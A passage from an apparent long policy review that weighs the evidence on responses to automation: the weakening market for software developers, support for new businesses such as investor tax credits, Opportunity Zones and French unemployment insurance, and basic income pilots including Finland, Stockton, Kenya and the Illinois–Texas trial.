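High interest rates and overhiring do not explain well why the slump in developer jobs has lasted so long. By the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve had cut its rate below 4 percent and companies had had three years to shed the extra staff. AI probably explains a growing part of the weakness since 2024. Payroll records support this, since employment fell among the youngest developers while it grew among older ones, though a hiring freeze for any reason would also hurt the youngest most.

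Programmers can also lose their jobs because of AI that hasn't replaced them, since a company that needs money for chips may cut developers. Oracle was cutting staff while it spent more on AI data centres.

### The safe job that stopped being safe

In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave developers of applications a 4 percent probability of automation and developers of systems software 13 percent. They gave 48 percent to "computer programmers", a narrower category of people who mostly turn other people's designs into code. This ranking looked accurate for ten years, as the number of developers grew by about half and the number of computer programmers fell from about 330,000 to about 120,000.

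AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Spotify says its best developers stopped writing code themselves in December 2025, and Anthropic estimates that AI could automate nearly 75 percent of programming tasks, as Broady and colleagues note. If those tasks take 75 percent of programmers' time and checking the AI's work takes none, demand for software would have to quadruple to keep every programmer busy.

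Frey and Osborne partly anticipated this, writing in 2013 that algorithms might eventually learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specification. Their scores didn't reflect that possibility, because they treated originality as a barrier to automation and developers' work requires a lot of it.

The results of this advice therefore depended heavily on when people took it. Someone who finished a bootcamp in 2014 paid about $10,000 and had eight years of rising demand in which to become an experienced developer. Someone who enrolled in 2022 paid more and graduated into mass layoffs. A student who began a four-year computing degree in 2022 graduated in 2026, when AI could do much of the work that companies used to give beginners. Jonathan Kim, a would-be software engineer in the United States, applied for more than 600 jobs in 50 weeks, according to The Star's *From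 bootcamp to bust* (2025).

A 15-year-old who chooses computing because programmers are scarce won't finish college for about seven years, and nobody in 2016 could have known what the market would look like in 2023. General skills are a safer choice over that long a period. Campaigners for school computing now rely less on the argument that programmers are scarce. In May 2025 more than 250 chief executives urged states to require computer science for graduation, according to K-12 Dive, and Code.org argues that students need the subject to understand AI. This new argument may well be right, but nobody has tested it yet.

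The premise **partly held**. Programmers were scarce until 2022 but not afterward, and the evidence never showed that almost anyone could become one. Governments **adopted the advice in altered form**. Congress refused to fund it, but most states told their high schools to offer computing. The results are **mixed**, because school courses led more students to computing degrees but probably raised earnings by much less than the Maryland estimate. It is unknown whether commercial bootcamps raised their students' pay.

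## Tax breaks and other support for new businesses

Support for new businesses seemed to avoid a problem that students face when choosing a career, which is guessing what skills employers will want years later. Founders would find out for themselves what people wanted to buy and whom to hire. Brynjolfsson and McAfee made this case in *The Second Machine Age*, their 2015 open letter listed entrepreneurship among the areas that needed new policy, and McKinsey's 2017 report on automation urged governments to encourage business formation. None gave much detail about how to do this. Governments mostly used existing tools, such as tax credits for investors and courses for would-be founders. The United States also added a tax break for poor areas and an immigration rule for foreign founders.

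### Was America running out of new businesses?

The case for supporting start-ups relied heavily on a 2010 calculation by Tim Kane of the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship. Kane found that between 1977 and 2005, companies in their first year added about 3 million jobs a year on average, while all older companies together lost about 1 million. Americans were also starting fewer companies, and firms less than a year old fell from about 12 percent of US employers in the late 1980s to about 8 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. If new companies supplied all the growth in jobs and their numbers kept falling, the economy would be losing its main source of replacement jobs as automation spread.

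Kane's comparison overstates start-ups' contribution to job growth, because a company in its first year has no jobs to cut and can only add them. If it closes in its third year, the loss counts against older companies. Using the same Census records, the economist John Haltiwanger and colleagues found that closures eliminate about 40 percent of new firms' jobs within five years. Many of the survivors hardly grow, and a small minority of fast-growing young firms does most of the hiring.

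The decline was real when the advisers wrote, but it soon reversed, at least in the best-known statistic, the Census Bureau's count of applications for an Employer Identification Number. A business needs this tax number before it can hire, but many people with no plans to hire also get one, for example to open a business bank account. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, put the monthly average at 292,344 applications in 2018 and 2019 and 495,666 from January 2025 to October 2026, an increase of 70 percent.

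Few of these applicants intend to employ anyone. Of the 501,609 who applied in October 2026, 34,131 (6.8 percent) said they planned to pay wages, and the Census Bureau expects 27,867 (5.6 percent) to have a payroll within a year. The share is expected to remain small after two years. For November 2025, the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) reported 535,041 applications and projected that 31,434 would become employers within one year and 42,435 (8 percent) within two.

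According to the consumer website Finder, the bureau's one-year projection of new employers has averaged 10.2 percent of applications since 2005. At that rate, the 292,344 monthly applications of 2018 and 2019 would have produced about 29,800 employers a month, slightly more than the bureau projects for October 2026. The calculation is rough because it uses an average over two decades, but it suggests that 200,000 extra applications a month have added no employers.

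Wink (2026) reports in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* that solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, while filings by businesses that plan to pay wages are below their 2019 level. Full-time owners have stayed at about 6.1 percent of working Americans. Wink gives the example of a home health aide who works for an agency and gets a tax number so that she can see private clients at weekends. She counts as a new business, although she still has the same main job.

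John Haltiwanger and Ryan Decker found in 2023 that the surge in business applications during the pandemic also led to more new employers. That increase seems to have faded by 2026.

### Tax credits for investors

Many states tried to steer more money to young companies through angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into start-ups in return for a stake. Maine introduced the first tax credit for them in 1988, and 30 other states had followed by 2018. On average, a state took 34 percent of the amount invested off the investor's income tax bill, whether or not the company succeeded. Officials liked the idea because it left the choice of companies to investors with money at stake.

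Denes, Howell and colleagues (2020) tested the credits in *Investor Tax Credits and Entrepreneurship* with a difference-in-differences comparison, which was possible because states started and ended their schemes in different years. They found that a state's economy, politics and finances did not predict when it would adopt a credit. This makes the comparison more trustworthy, because a state that introduced credits during a boom would have gained start-ups anyway.

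State angel tax credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 percent and the number of individual angel investors by about 31 percent. They had no detectable effect on the number of start-ups, jobs at young companies, patents, or the number of companies sold or listed on a stock exchange. States gave up $8.1 billion in tax revenue. Because small schemes might not change statewide totals, Denes and colleagues also compared companies whose investors received a credit with state-approved companies whose investors did not, and again found no difference.

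Most of the new angel investors were local and had little experience, and much of the extra money went to companies with poor growth prospects. Professional investors barely reacted. In a survey of 1,411 angels, 51 percent rated tax credits as not at all important to their decisions, as did 71 percent of the most experienced, while 97 percent called the management team very or extremely important. Among those who explained why they dismissed the credits, 57 percent said they invest based on whether a company could be a "home run".

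That attitude makes sense for this type of investment. An angel may back 20 companies, lose everything on most of them and make the whole profit on one that grows fiftyfold. Someone who believes a company could do that will invest without a credit. A credit won't persuade someone who doubts it, because they still expect to lose the 66 percent of the stake that it doesn't cover.

Some of the new investment may have happened anyway. At 35 percent of the companies that benefited, at least one investor was an executive or an executive's relative, compared with 8 percent of angel-backed companies on AngelList, a website that connects start-ups with investors. If a founder's sister already planned to put $100,000 into the family firm and registers as an angel first, the state gives her $34,000 but the firm gets no extra money. In the 2022 version of the study, Denes and colleagues also concluded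 that angel money partly replaced finance that companies would have found elsewhere.

A tax credit for angel investors can be very expensive when it also goes to investments that would have happened anyway. Suppose angels would make 100 investments of $100,000 without a credit and 118 with it. If all of them claim it, the state gives up about $4 million to attract $1.8 million in extra investment. The real cost was lower because many angels never claim the credit.

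Even the genuinely new deals could not create many jobs unless they reached the few companies that grow. In a hypothetical state with 100 new companies, 95 might stay at two employees and five might reach 50, which gives 190 jobs in the small companies and 250 in the others. A subsidy that produces 18 more small companies adds 36 jobs. One more fast-growing company adds 50, but neither officials nor inexperienced investors can reliably predict which company will grow.

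Subsidies paid directly to companies have done better. Sabrina Howell, one of Denes's co-authors, found in 2017 that an early-stage research grant of about $150,000 from the US Energy Department roughly doubled a small company's chance of later attracting venture capital. She compared firms that just won a grant with similar firms that just missed one. Catherine Fazio, Jorge Guzman and Scott Stern, in a study highlighted by ITIF (2019), estimated that state tax credits for companies' research spending raised business formation by 7.5 percent, and by 20 percent once a credit had been in place for ten years. Their estimate deserves less confidence than Howell's because a lot can change in a state over ten years. Still, companies have to do research to earn this credit, while angel investors could earn theirs without changing their behavior.

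### Did displaced workers become founders?

The people who lost jobs to machines were not necessarily the people who would start new companies. Unemployed people do start businesses, especially when jobs are scarce. According to figures the economist Robert Fairlie compiled for the Kauffman Foundation, about 13 percent of new business owners in 2019 had been unemployed just beforehand, compared with about 30 percent in 2020. Most of these businesses employ only their owner.

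The US government has tested whether training helps. Between 2003 and 2005, the Labor Department and the Small Business Administration ran Project GATE (Growing America through Entrepreneurship), which offered free courses and individual advice in Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Maine. Anyone who wanted to start or expand a business could apply, and a lottery decided who got the services. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, calls the project the largest randomized evaluation of entrepreneurship training ever, with more than 4,000 participants.

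Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman's *Behind the GATE Experiment* followed participants for up to five years. People who were unemployed at the start were more likely to own a business soon after the training, but that effect disappeared in later surveys. The training had no detectable effect on participants' sales, earnings or number of employees. The training also had no lasting benefit for the people most likely to have trouble borrowing or to face discrimination from employers, who might have been expected to gain most.

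France tried insurance instead of courses and got a much larger response. Before 2001, unemployed people who started a business lost their unemployment benefits, even if the business failed a few months later. A reform let them keep their remaining rights to benefits for up to three years and topped up their income while the business was young. A founder entitled to €1,200 a month whose business brought in €300 would get the other €900. A founder who earned more than €1,200 would get nothing, so the scheme cost little when a business did well.

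The French reform took effect during a downturn, which would have distorted a simple before-and-after comparison. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity*, therefore compared industries by the share of their new firms that were sole proprietorships, the type of business that unemployed people usually start. New registrations grew 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the largest share than in the quarter with the smallest.

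Hombert and colleagues found no sign that the safety net attracted businesses with poor prospects. The new firms were as likely as earlier ones to hire, grow and survive their first two years, and their founders were just as well educated. New firms in the industries that the reform affected most did not borrow more, which suggests that fear of losing the benefit, more than a shortage of credit, had kept people from starting businesses.

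The reform had a much smaller effect on the number of jobs. New firms created between 9,000 and 24,000 extra jobs a year, but competing firms with five or fewer employees lost about 8,000. The net gain was therefore between 1,000 and 16,000 jobs a year, and when Hombert and colleagues measured employment in new and small firms together, they could not distinguish the gain from zero. France did get better jobs, since output per worker was about €7,000 a year higher in the new firms than in the shrinking ones.

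American founders might respond less, because US unemployment benefits are smaller and in most states last at most 26 weeks, which is too short for many businesses to start earning. A US programme called Self-Employment Assistance lets some unemployed people draw an allowance while they start a business, but only a few states have ever run it, and on a very small scale. The White House report of 2016 called for better unemployment insurance but gave little attention to how it could help founders. On this evidence, supporting founders through unemployment insurance was probably a more promising way to encourage new businesses than anything aimed at investors.

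### Opportunity Zones

In December 2017 Congress created a much bigger tax break, more in response to regional decline than to robots. Governors picked about 8,760 mostly poor neighbourhoods as Opportunity Zones. Someone who sells shares at a profit can postpone the tax by putting the profit into a fund that invests in a zone, and owes no tax on the new investment's gains after holding it for ten years. The rules don't require these funds to create jobs.

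The economists Patrick Kennedy and Harrison Wheeler found from tax returns for 2019 that about 5 percent of the zones had received roughly four fifths of the money and that a large majority had received none. Much of the money went into property. A tax break on future gains is worth most where prices are likely to rise, so it draws investors to neighbourhoods that are already improving.

Studies of whether Opportunity Zones created jobs have reached different results. Matthew Freedman, Shantanu Khanna and David Neumark compared people living in the zones with people in similar neighbourhoods that governors had not picked, and found little or no effect on zone residents' employment, earnings or poverty by 2019. Alina Arefeva and colleagues measured employment at workplaces instead, and found that it grew 3 to 4.5 percentage points faster in urban zones than in comparable places over the first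 two years. Both results can be right, since a company in a zone can hire people who live elsewhere. A company can also move a few streets to get inside the boundary, which adds jobs to the zone but not to the city.

Supporters of Opportunity Zones now emphasise housing. The Economic Innovation Group, the think tank that promoted the idea, credits the zones with several hundred thousand new homes. That would be a real achievement, but it is not the same as creating new companies. Congress made the tax break permanent in 2025, and a new set of zones takes effect in January 2027.

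### A rule for immigrant founders

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted more skilled immigrants partly because so many of them start companies. Later evidence supports this claim well. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that immigrants are about 80 percent more likely than people born in the United States to found a firm, and immigrants' firms include large employers as well as small ones.

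Congress never created a start-up visa, so the Obama administration issued the International Entrepreneur Rule in January 2017, its last month. The rule let foreign founders stay for up to 30 months, with one possible extension, if they owned at least 10 percent of a young company that had raised $250,000 from established US investors or $100,000 in government grants. The Department of Homeland Security expected about 2,940 founders a year to qualify.

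The Trump administration delayed the rule that July, a week before it was due to start. A court ordered the department to accept applications in December, but the department then proposed to abolish the rule and did not withdraw that proposal until 2021, under President Biden. The department appears to have approved at most a few dozen founders in the rule's first years. The rule gives founders only discretionary permission to stay, with no route of its own to permanent residence, and few people would build a company on permission that the next administration could withdraw. Its failure is therefore very weak evidence of what a secure start-up visa would do.

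### One-person companies

The advisers assumed that new companies would need workers. AI weakens that assumption, because a founder can now use it for work that once went to a programmer, a copywriter or a bookkeeper. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least 4 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business, though this includes people who may not have a business yet.

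The best evidence on what these founders produce comes from Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software and other digital products. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, examined 160,143 launches. Annual launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out, and by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams. Teams also had ChatGPT, so the comparison measures only how much more it helped people working alone, not its whole effect.

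Solo makers released no update within a year for 97 percent of their products, up from 95 percent before ChatGPT. Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent. Votes on a website for technology enthusiasts are a weak measure of commercial success, but the results don't suggest that AI has made it easier for one person to build a leading product.

A Chinese study found a similar pattern in firm size. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used company registrations up to the end of 2024 to compare areas of China where many people had AI skills with areas where few did. After ChatGPT's release, areas with more AI skills gained many more new firms, and the increase equaled 6 percent of all new firms nationally. All of the increase came from small firms, and fewer large ones started.

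*AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili's 2026 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, separates business applications that showed signs of plans to hire from those that did not. In four sectors exposed to AI, including finance and professional services, applications without such signs rose 26.8 percent between early 2024 and early 2026, while applications likely to lead to hiring fell 6.4 percent. In construction and wholesale trade, applications without signs of hiring plans fell 0.4 percent. Solo self-employment rose 20 percent between 2022–23 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI and hardly changed in the ten least exposed.

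Palagashvili presents these patterns as descriptive, while Duprey is more confident that AI is the main reason for the boom in applications. AI can't explain the surge of 2020, which came two years before ChatGPT. It is a more plausible explanation for the rise from 385,555 applications in January 2025 to 513,819 that September, but a weak job market could also explain that rise. In federal surveys, a management consultant who registers a one-person consultancy after failing to find a job looks the same as one who left a good job to pursue an opportunity.

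AI may also lead ambitious start-ups to hire fewer people. Wink describes a software founder who had planned to hire a dozen engineers, but kept her first three employees and now hesitates to fill a junior post because AI tools do more of the work. But Palagashvili cites a field experiment in which start-ups that learned to use AI gained customers and revenue and did not need fewer workers. If the founder is typical, supporting new businesses will replace fewer lost jobs than it would have in 2014, even if the businesses succeed.

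The premise **partly held**. Business formation was declining and young companies do create many jobs, but when business applications later boomed, the number of employers did not rise to match. Governments **adopted the advice in altered form**. Most of their money went to investors, many of the state credits were older than the advice, and the rule for immigrant founders went almost unused. The results are **mixed**. Investor credits and Project GATE created no detectable jobs, French insurance led to many more firms but few if any extra jobs, and researchers still disagree about Opportunity Zones.

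## Basic income pilots

Advocates of a basic income were planning for an economy that might no longer need people to work, in which retraining workers and supporting new companies would not make sense. If machines took most of the jobs, as Martin Ford feared, people would need another source of income. Some advocates wanted to fund a basic income by taxing robots.

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI, made a more cautious case. In *Basic Income* (Altman, January 2016), he offered to fund a study. He was "fairly confident" that some version of a basic income would eventually arrive on a national scale, as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created enormous wealth. But he thought there was little data on whether people who received the money would play video games or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they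 would create more economic value than they received. He also thought the effect on the cost of living was important, but left it out of the study.

That May, Altman and two colleagues announced a trial run in Oakland, California, to practise paying people and collecting data before a larger study. *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016) argued that machines good enough to replace workers would also make goods plentiful and living much cheaper, so a country that needed a basic income could afford one. In tweets that Fortune (2016) reproduced, Altman also called it a cushion on the way to "the jobs of the future". That describes help for people between jobs, a much smaller problem than a permanent shortage of work.

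The obvious objection to a basic income was its cost. According to a magazine profile of Altman, quoted in the Rough Type blog post *Silicon Valley has our backs*, giving every American $24,000 would cost nearly $8 trillion a year, more than double federal tax revenue. Altman told Business Insider that "the math will work" once automation came. He was less sure that people would be happier, because they might depend on their jobs for meaning.

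*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 in the United States alone. Nearly all tested a guaranteed income, not a basic income. Six of the best-known pilots worldwide differed a lot in size and generosity.

| Pilot | Monthly payment | People paid | Comparison group | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €560 | 2,000 unemployed people | About 173,000 | 2017 to 2018 |
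| Ontario | Up to C$1,416 for a single person | More than 4,000 on low incomes | More than 2,000 | Planned for three years, ended March 2019 |
| Stockton, California | $500 | 131 residents | 200 | February 2019 to January 2021 |
| Kenya (GiveDirectly) | About $22.50 per adult | More than 20,000 villagers | 100 villages | Two or 12 years, or a single lump sum |
| Germany | €1,200 | 122 people living alone | 1,580 | June 2021 to May 2024 |
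| Illinois and Texas | $1,000 | 1,000 on low incomes | 2,000, paid $50 a month | November 2020 to October 2023 |

### Finland and Ontario

The Finnish government ran the first nationwide randomized trial of a basic income in a rich country. It randomly selected 2,000 people from about 175,000 aged 25 to 58 who were receiving the minimum unemployment benefit (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen 2021, *Removing Welfare Traps*). The law made participation compulsory.

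The payment roughly equalled the benefit it replaced, so people who stayed out of work were no better off. But they no longer had to look for work to keep the money, and they kept all of it if they found a job. Normally, an unemployed person who took a job at €2,000 a month lost on average 65.5 percent of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits, and kept €690. In the trial, the loss fell to 42.5 percent, and the same person kept €1,150.

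If those losses had been what kept people out of work, many more recipients should have taken jobs. In 2017 they worked an average of 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, a difference that could easily be chance. In 2018 they worked 6.6 days more, on an average of 77. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but in January 2018 the government also began cutting the benefits of unemployed people who did too little work or training. The rule affected the comparison group more than the recipients, so nobody can say how much of the second-year gain came from the basic income.

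Recipients also kept using job centres. They spent about 97 days in training and other employment programmes in 2017, only 11 percent fewer than the comparison group. Verho and colleagues think recipients took part mainly because people on these programmes get extra money.

In a survey by Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered, so the gap may partly reflect who replied. The employment results don't have this problem because they come from official registers.

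Ontario's pilot was closer to a negative income tax than to a basic income. The province offered a single person up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned. Someone earning C$20,000 would get C$6,989, and the payment fell to zero at earnings of about C$34,000. People with disabilities could get up to C$500 a month more.

Ontario finished enrolling people in its pilot in April 2018. A Conservative government won the election that June and cancelled the pilot on July 31, before it had produced any results, as Reints (2018) reported in *Backlash Erupts in Canadian Province After Government Kills Basic Income Test*. Lisa MacLeod, the minister responsible, said the pilot was failing. *Ontario, Canada*, published by BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, reports that she also said a project for fewer than 4,000 people offered no hope to nearly two million Ontarians in poverty.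 That objection would apply to any small pilot.

The official evaluators lost their contract before they had collected any meaningful data. One of them later joined a university team that surveyed former recipients around Hamilton, and *Southern Ontario's Basic Income Experience* (Ferdosi, McDowell and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. Nearly 80 percent said their health had improved, and 26 percent had started a course. Basic Income Today's *New study of Ontario's canceled basic income experiment* reported that three quarters of those who had a job before the pilot kept working, and said this shattered the belief that basic income discourages work.

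The survey can't support that conclusion. A quarter of the workers stopped working, but without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have stopped anyway. Only 217 people took part, from about 1,000 enrolled households, according to the Niagara Knowledge Exchange. They had also just lost the payments, which may have made them remember the payments more fondly.

### Stockton, Kenya and Germany

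Stockton, California, which had gone bankrupt in 2012, paid some of its residents with private donations. After one year, the share of recipients with a full-time job had risen from 28 to 40 percent, while the comparison group's share had risen from 32 to 37 percent. The 7-point difference between these gains became one of the most quoted results in the American debate. But with 131 people in one group and 200 in the other, chance could produce a gap of up to about 11 points in either direction. The second year coincided with the pandemic.

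The charity GiveDirectly ran a much larger trial in Kenya. It paid every adult in 195 villages and used another 100 villages for comparison. It randomly chose which villages got monthly payments for 12 years, which got them for two years, and which got a lump sum of about $500 per adult. In 2023, Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues reported on roughly the first two years. Villagers worked as much as before overall, but did less work for wages and more in their own businesses.

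Villages that expected 12 years of payments gained more businesses than those that expected two years, although both had so far received the same amount. The lump sum did at least as well as the 12-year payments, probably because starting a shop takes more money than people can quickly save from $22.50 a month. Some recipients of the 12-year payments solved this problem by pooling their money in savings clubs.

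Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, which a charity funded with private donations, chose people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had low to middle incomes. In the results published in 2025, recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group. They also saved more and reported better mental health. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis that includes official records, found no effect on whether people had a job and a small increase in training or education. Recipients may also have shifted slightly to part-time work, but the difference was within the range of chance. If real, the shift would cost the government about €90 in lost revenue for every €1,200 paid.

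With only 122 recipients, the German trial could have missed a modest fall in employment. If about 85 percent of recipients would have worked without the payments, chance alone could shift the measured employment rate by roughly 6 percentage points either way.

### The trial in Illinois and Texas

Altman's project became OpenResearch, a non-profit that ran the best American trial. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto, where the lead economist works. The results on work are in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026).

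The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40 percent. The researchers invited people to a programme that would pay "$50 or more" a month. They paid everyone $50 for several months before drawing lots for the larger payment, which gave those likely to drop out early time to do so. The comparison group kept getting $50, which gave its members a reason to stay in touch. In the final main survey, 96 percent of participants responded.

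The payments reduced employment by 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. This estimate combines surveys, in which the fall was 2.3 points, with the records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies, in which it was 6.6 points. The records leave out some contract and gig work, so the larger fall could mean that recipients had moved into such jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign of this. The combined estimate has grown with revisions, from 2.0 points in July 2024 to 3.9 in the September 2025 version and then to 4.1.

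Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, an average that includes people without jobs, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients' own earnings and other income fell by about $1,800 a year, or 5.4 percent. For each dollar from the programme, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. The gap in employment widened during the second and third years, then narrowed as the payments neared their end.

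Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality, although advocates had hoped that people would use the security to find better jobs. They could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. Recipients applied for fewer jobs on average, although they were more likely to apply for at least one. They were more interested in starting a business but not detectably more likely to start one. People in their twenties may have studied more, though the evidence is weak.

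These results answer most of Altman's questions. Recipients did not quit work in large numbers, but they spent more of their extra time on leisure than on anything else. They were happier for about a year, and then the difference disappeared. They did not create more economic value than they received, at least within three years. Economists who forecast the results in advance were fairly close on how much people would work, so the trial probably surprised campaigners more than economists.

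The drop of 4 points is modest. About 59 of every 100 recipients had a job by the combined measure, compared with about 63 of every 100 people without the large payments. The lost tax revenue was only about 4 cents for each dollar paid. A government that wants to make poor people better off might accept that loss, especially since recipients chose to use some of the money to have more free time.

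### Two readings of the American evidence

The 122 American pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, but only 30 of them were randomized trials with published results on employment. Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found that the payments in those 30 trials raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

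| Pilot | People paid | Payment | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 a month for 12 months | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | Up to $400 a month for 9 months | +0.2 points |
| Illinois and Texas | 1,000 | $1,000 a month for 36 months | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | About $450 a month for two years | −5 points |

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviewed more than 40 pilots and reached the opposite conclusion, that cash strengthens employment. It reported that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 percent of the programmes with relevant findings. The Economic Security Project campaigns for cash payments and helped to fund the Stockton pilot. The two reviews cover many of the same pilots, so they disagree mostly because they count differently.

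Small samples explain part of the variation in results. Half of the 30 randomized pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If a pilot that size has 175 people in its comparison group and loses 37 percent of both groups, the average attrition, chance can move its result by about 14 percentage points either way. If cash really lowered employment by 4 points, more than a quarter of pilots that small would still show a rise. The published results run from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver, which is about what one would expect from many small, noisy trials.

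Chance explains the spread of the results better than their average, because it should push results up as often as down. The 26 smaller pilots average a gain of about 1.4 points, with a margin of error of more than 3 points, so they are compatible with a small fall in employment. Weighting all 30 results by the number of people paid changes the overall average from plus 0.8 to about minus 0.4. Some of the gains may also be real. Denver paid people without stable housing, and cash for a room or a bus pass might make a job possible for someone sleeping in a car.

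Attrition can also bias the results even when both groups lose the same share of people, and at 37 percent attrition, a small imbalance in who drops out is enough. Suppose half of each group has a job. If 22 of every 37 missing recipients are out of work, against 18 of every 37 people missing from the comparison group, the pilot will show a false employment gain of about 6 points. The opposite imbalance would produce a false loss.

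The average of minus 3.2 points across Corinth and Mayhew's four large pilots is less reliable than it looks. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55 percent of its original sample and relied on surveys alone, so its large size does not make its result reliable. The Illinois and Texas trial is the only one of the four known to combine a large sample with employers' records and very little attrition, so it deserves more weight than the other 29 results combined.

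The results also depend on how work is defined. Some pilots counted unpaid care at home as employment, which Corinth and Mayhew tried to exclude. The Economic Security Project, which concentrates on full-time jobs, reports that full-time employment among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 percentage points over the year. Corinth and Mayhew list no effect there on the share of people with any job. Both can be right if recipients moved from part-time to full-time work, but only 110 people received the money.

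Several of the Economic Security Project's strongest figures have no comparison group. In Seattle, employment among recipients rose from 37 to 66 percent during the pilot, and in Saint Paul, Minnesota, it rose from 49 to 63 percent. Many of these pilots started while the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when employment was rising for almost everyone.

The Illinois and Texas trial shows how misleading before-and-after figures can be. The share of recipients with a job rose from about 58 percent when the payments started to about 72 percent in the later surveys. But employment in the comparison group rose from 59 to 74 percent, so the cash slightly reduced employment.

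The Economic Security Project also argues that people who worked less mostly gave up overtime or a second job to be with their children. It cites the Illinois and Texas trial, in which single parents who got the money were 18 percent less likely to work two jobs. Across all participants, however, Vivalt and colleagues found that the fall in work came mainly from people leaving their main job. Time diaries showed no meaningful increase in childcare.

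The evidence favours Corinth and Mayhew. Large monthly payments probably reduce employment slightly among low-income Americans, and smaller or shorter payments may have no effect. The many positive results from small pilots and the stories of people who found better jobs are too weak to change this conclusion.

### What the pilots could not test

Ford and Altman were interested in a permanent payment to everyone, funded by the wealth that machines create, in an economy with too little work. No pilot had all of these features, and most had none.

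Most pilots were temporary. A 30-year-old who gets $1,000 a month for three years receives $36,000, but one who gets it until the age of 65 receives $420,000. Someone who would not give up a career for the smaller amount might do so for the larger one, or might use it to train as a doctor. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that under the usual assumptions, recipients who knew the money would stop would have saved about 90 percent of it and spent only about $95 more a month. They actually spent nearly all of it or used it to work less, so a permanent payment might change their behaviour less than theory suggests. The 12-year payments in Kenya are the best available test of this, but they are small and go to people in a very different economy.

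The American pilots mostly paid people on low incomes, who may reduce their work less than others would. In Illinois and Texas, participants with incomes above the poverty line cut their earnings more than poorer participants did. A study of American lottery winners, which Corinth and Mayhew cite, found that winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Recipients in Illinois and Texas earned about 16 cents less per dollar. Paying the whole population might therefore reduce work by more than the pilots suggest.

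A national scheme would also need new taxes, which pilot participants did not have to pay. Suppose a country has ten adults, eight of whom earn $60,000 each. Giving all ten $12,000 a year costs $120,000, which would take an extra tax of 25 percent on the workers' combined earnings of $480,000. Each worker would pay $15,000 and get $12,000 back, a net loss of $3,000, and would keep 25 cents less of every extra dollar earned. Participants in Illinois and Texas gained the full $12,000 a year. For most workers, a national basic income would therefore work quite differently from the pilots, and the tax might discourage work more than the payment did.

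Paying $1,000 a month to each of the about 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. Replacing some existing benefits would save money, but many poor households would then lose part of what the basic income gave them. Altman argued that advanced machines would create enough new wealth to cover the cost, but no pilot could test that claim.

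The most important difference is that participants could usually find work if they wanted it. In the economy that Ford feared, there would be too few jobs, so the American debate over whether cash reduces recipients' employment by 3 points or raises it by 1 would be almost irrelevant. Suppose 100 people want to work and there are only 80 jobs. If five workers quit to live on their basic income, five unemployed people can take their jobs, and 80 people are still working. Governments would need to know whether people can live well for decades without the prospect of a job, and whether the remaining taxpayers would keep supporting them.

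The pandemic was a poor test of basic income under high unemployment, even though American unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020. The federal government sent most households cheques and, for a time, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, so the comparison groups were getting large amounts of cash too. Most workers also expected their jobs to come back.

Rural Kenya comes closer to an economy with few formal jobs, and villagers who received money there started businesses. But they had lacked money to invest, and there was still plenty of work for small shops and motorcycle taxis. In a rich country where machines did most of the work, a new business would have to compete with the machines.

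Small pilots also can't show what happens when everybody gets the money. Giving 1,000 people in two states more to spend would not lead landlords to raise rents across Chicago, but giving it to every tenant might. People might also feel very differently about not working if their friends had stopped too. Altman set aside the question of living costs in 2016, and only a trial that pays whole communities, as GiveDirectly's does, can begin to answer it.

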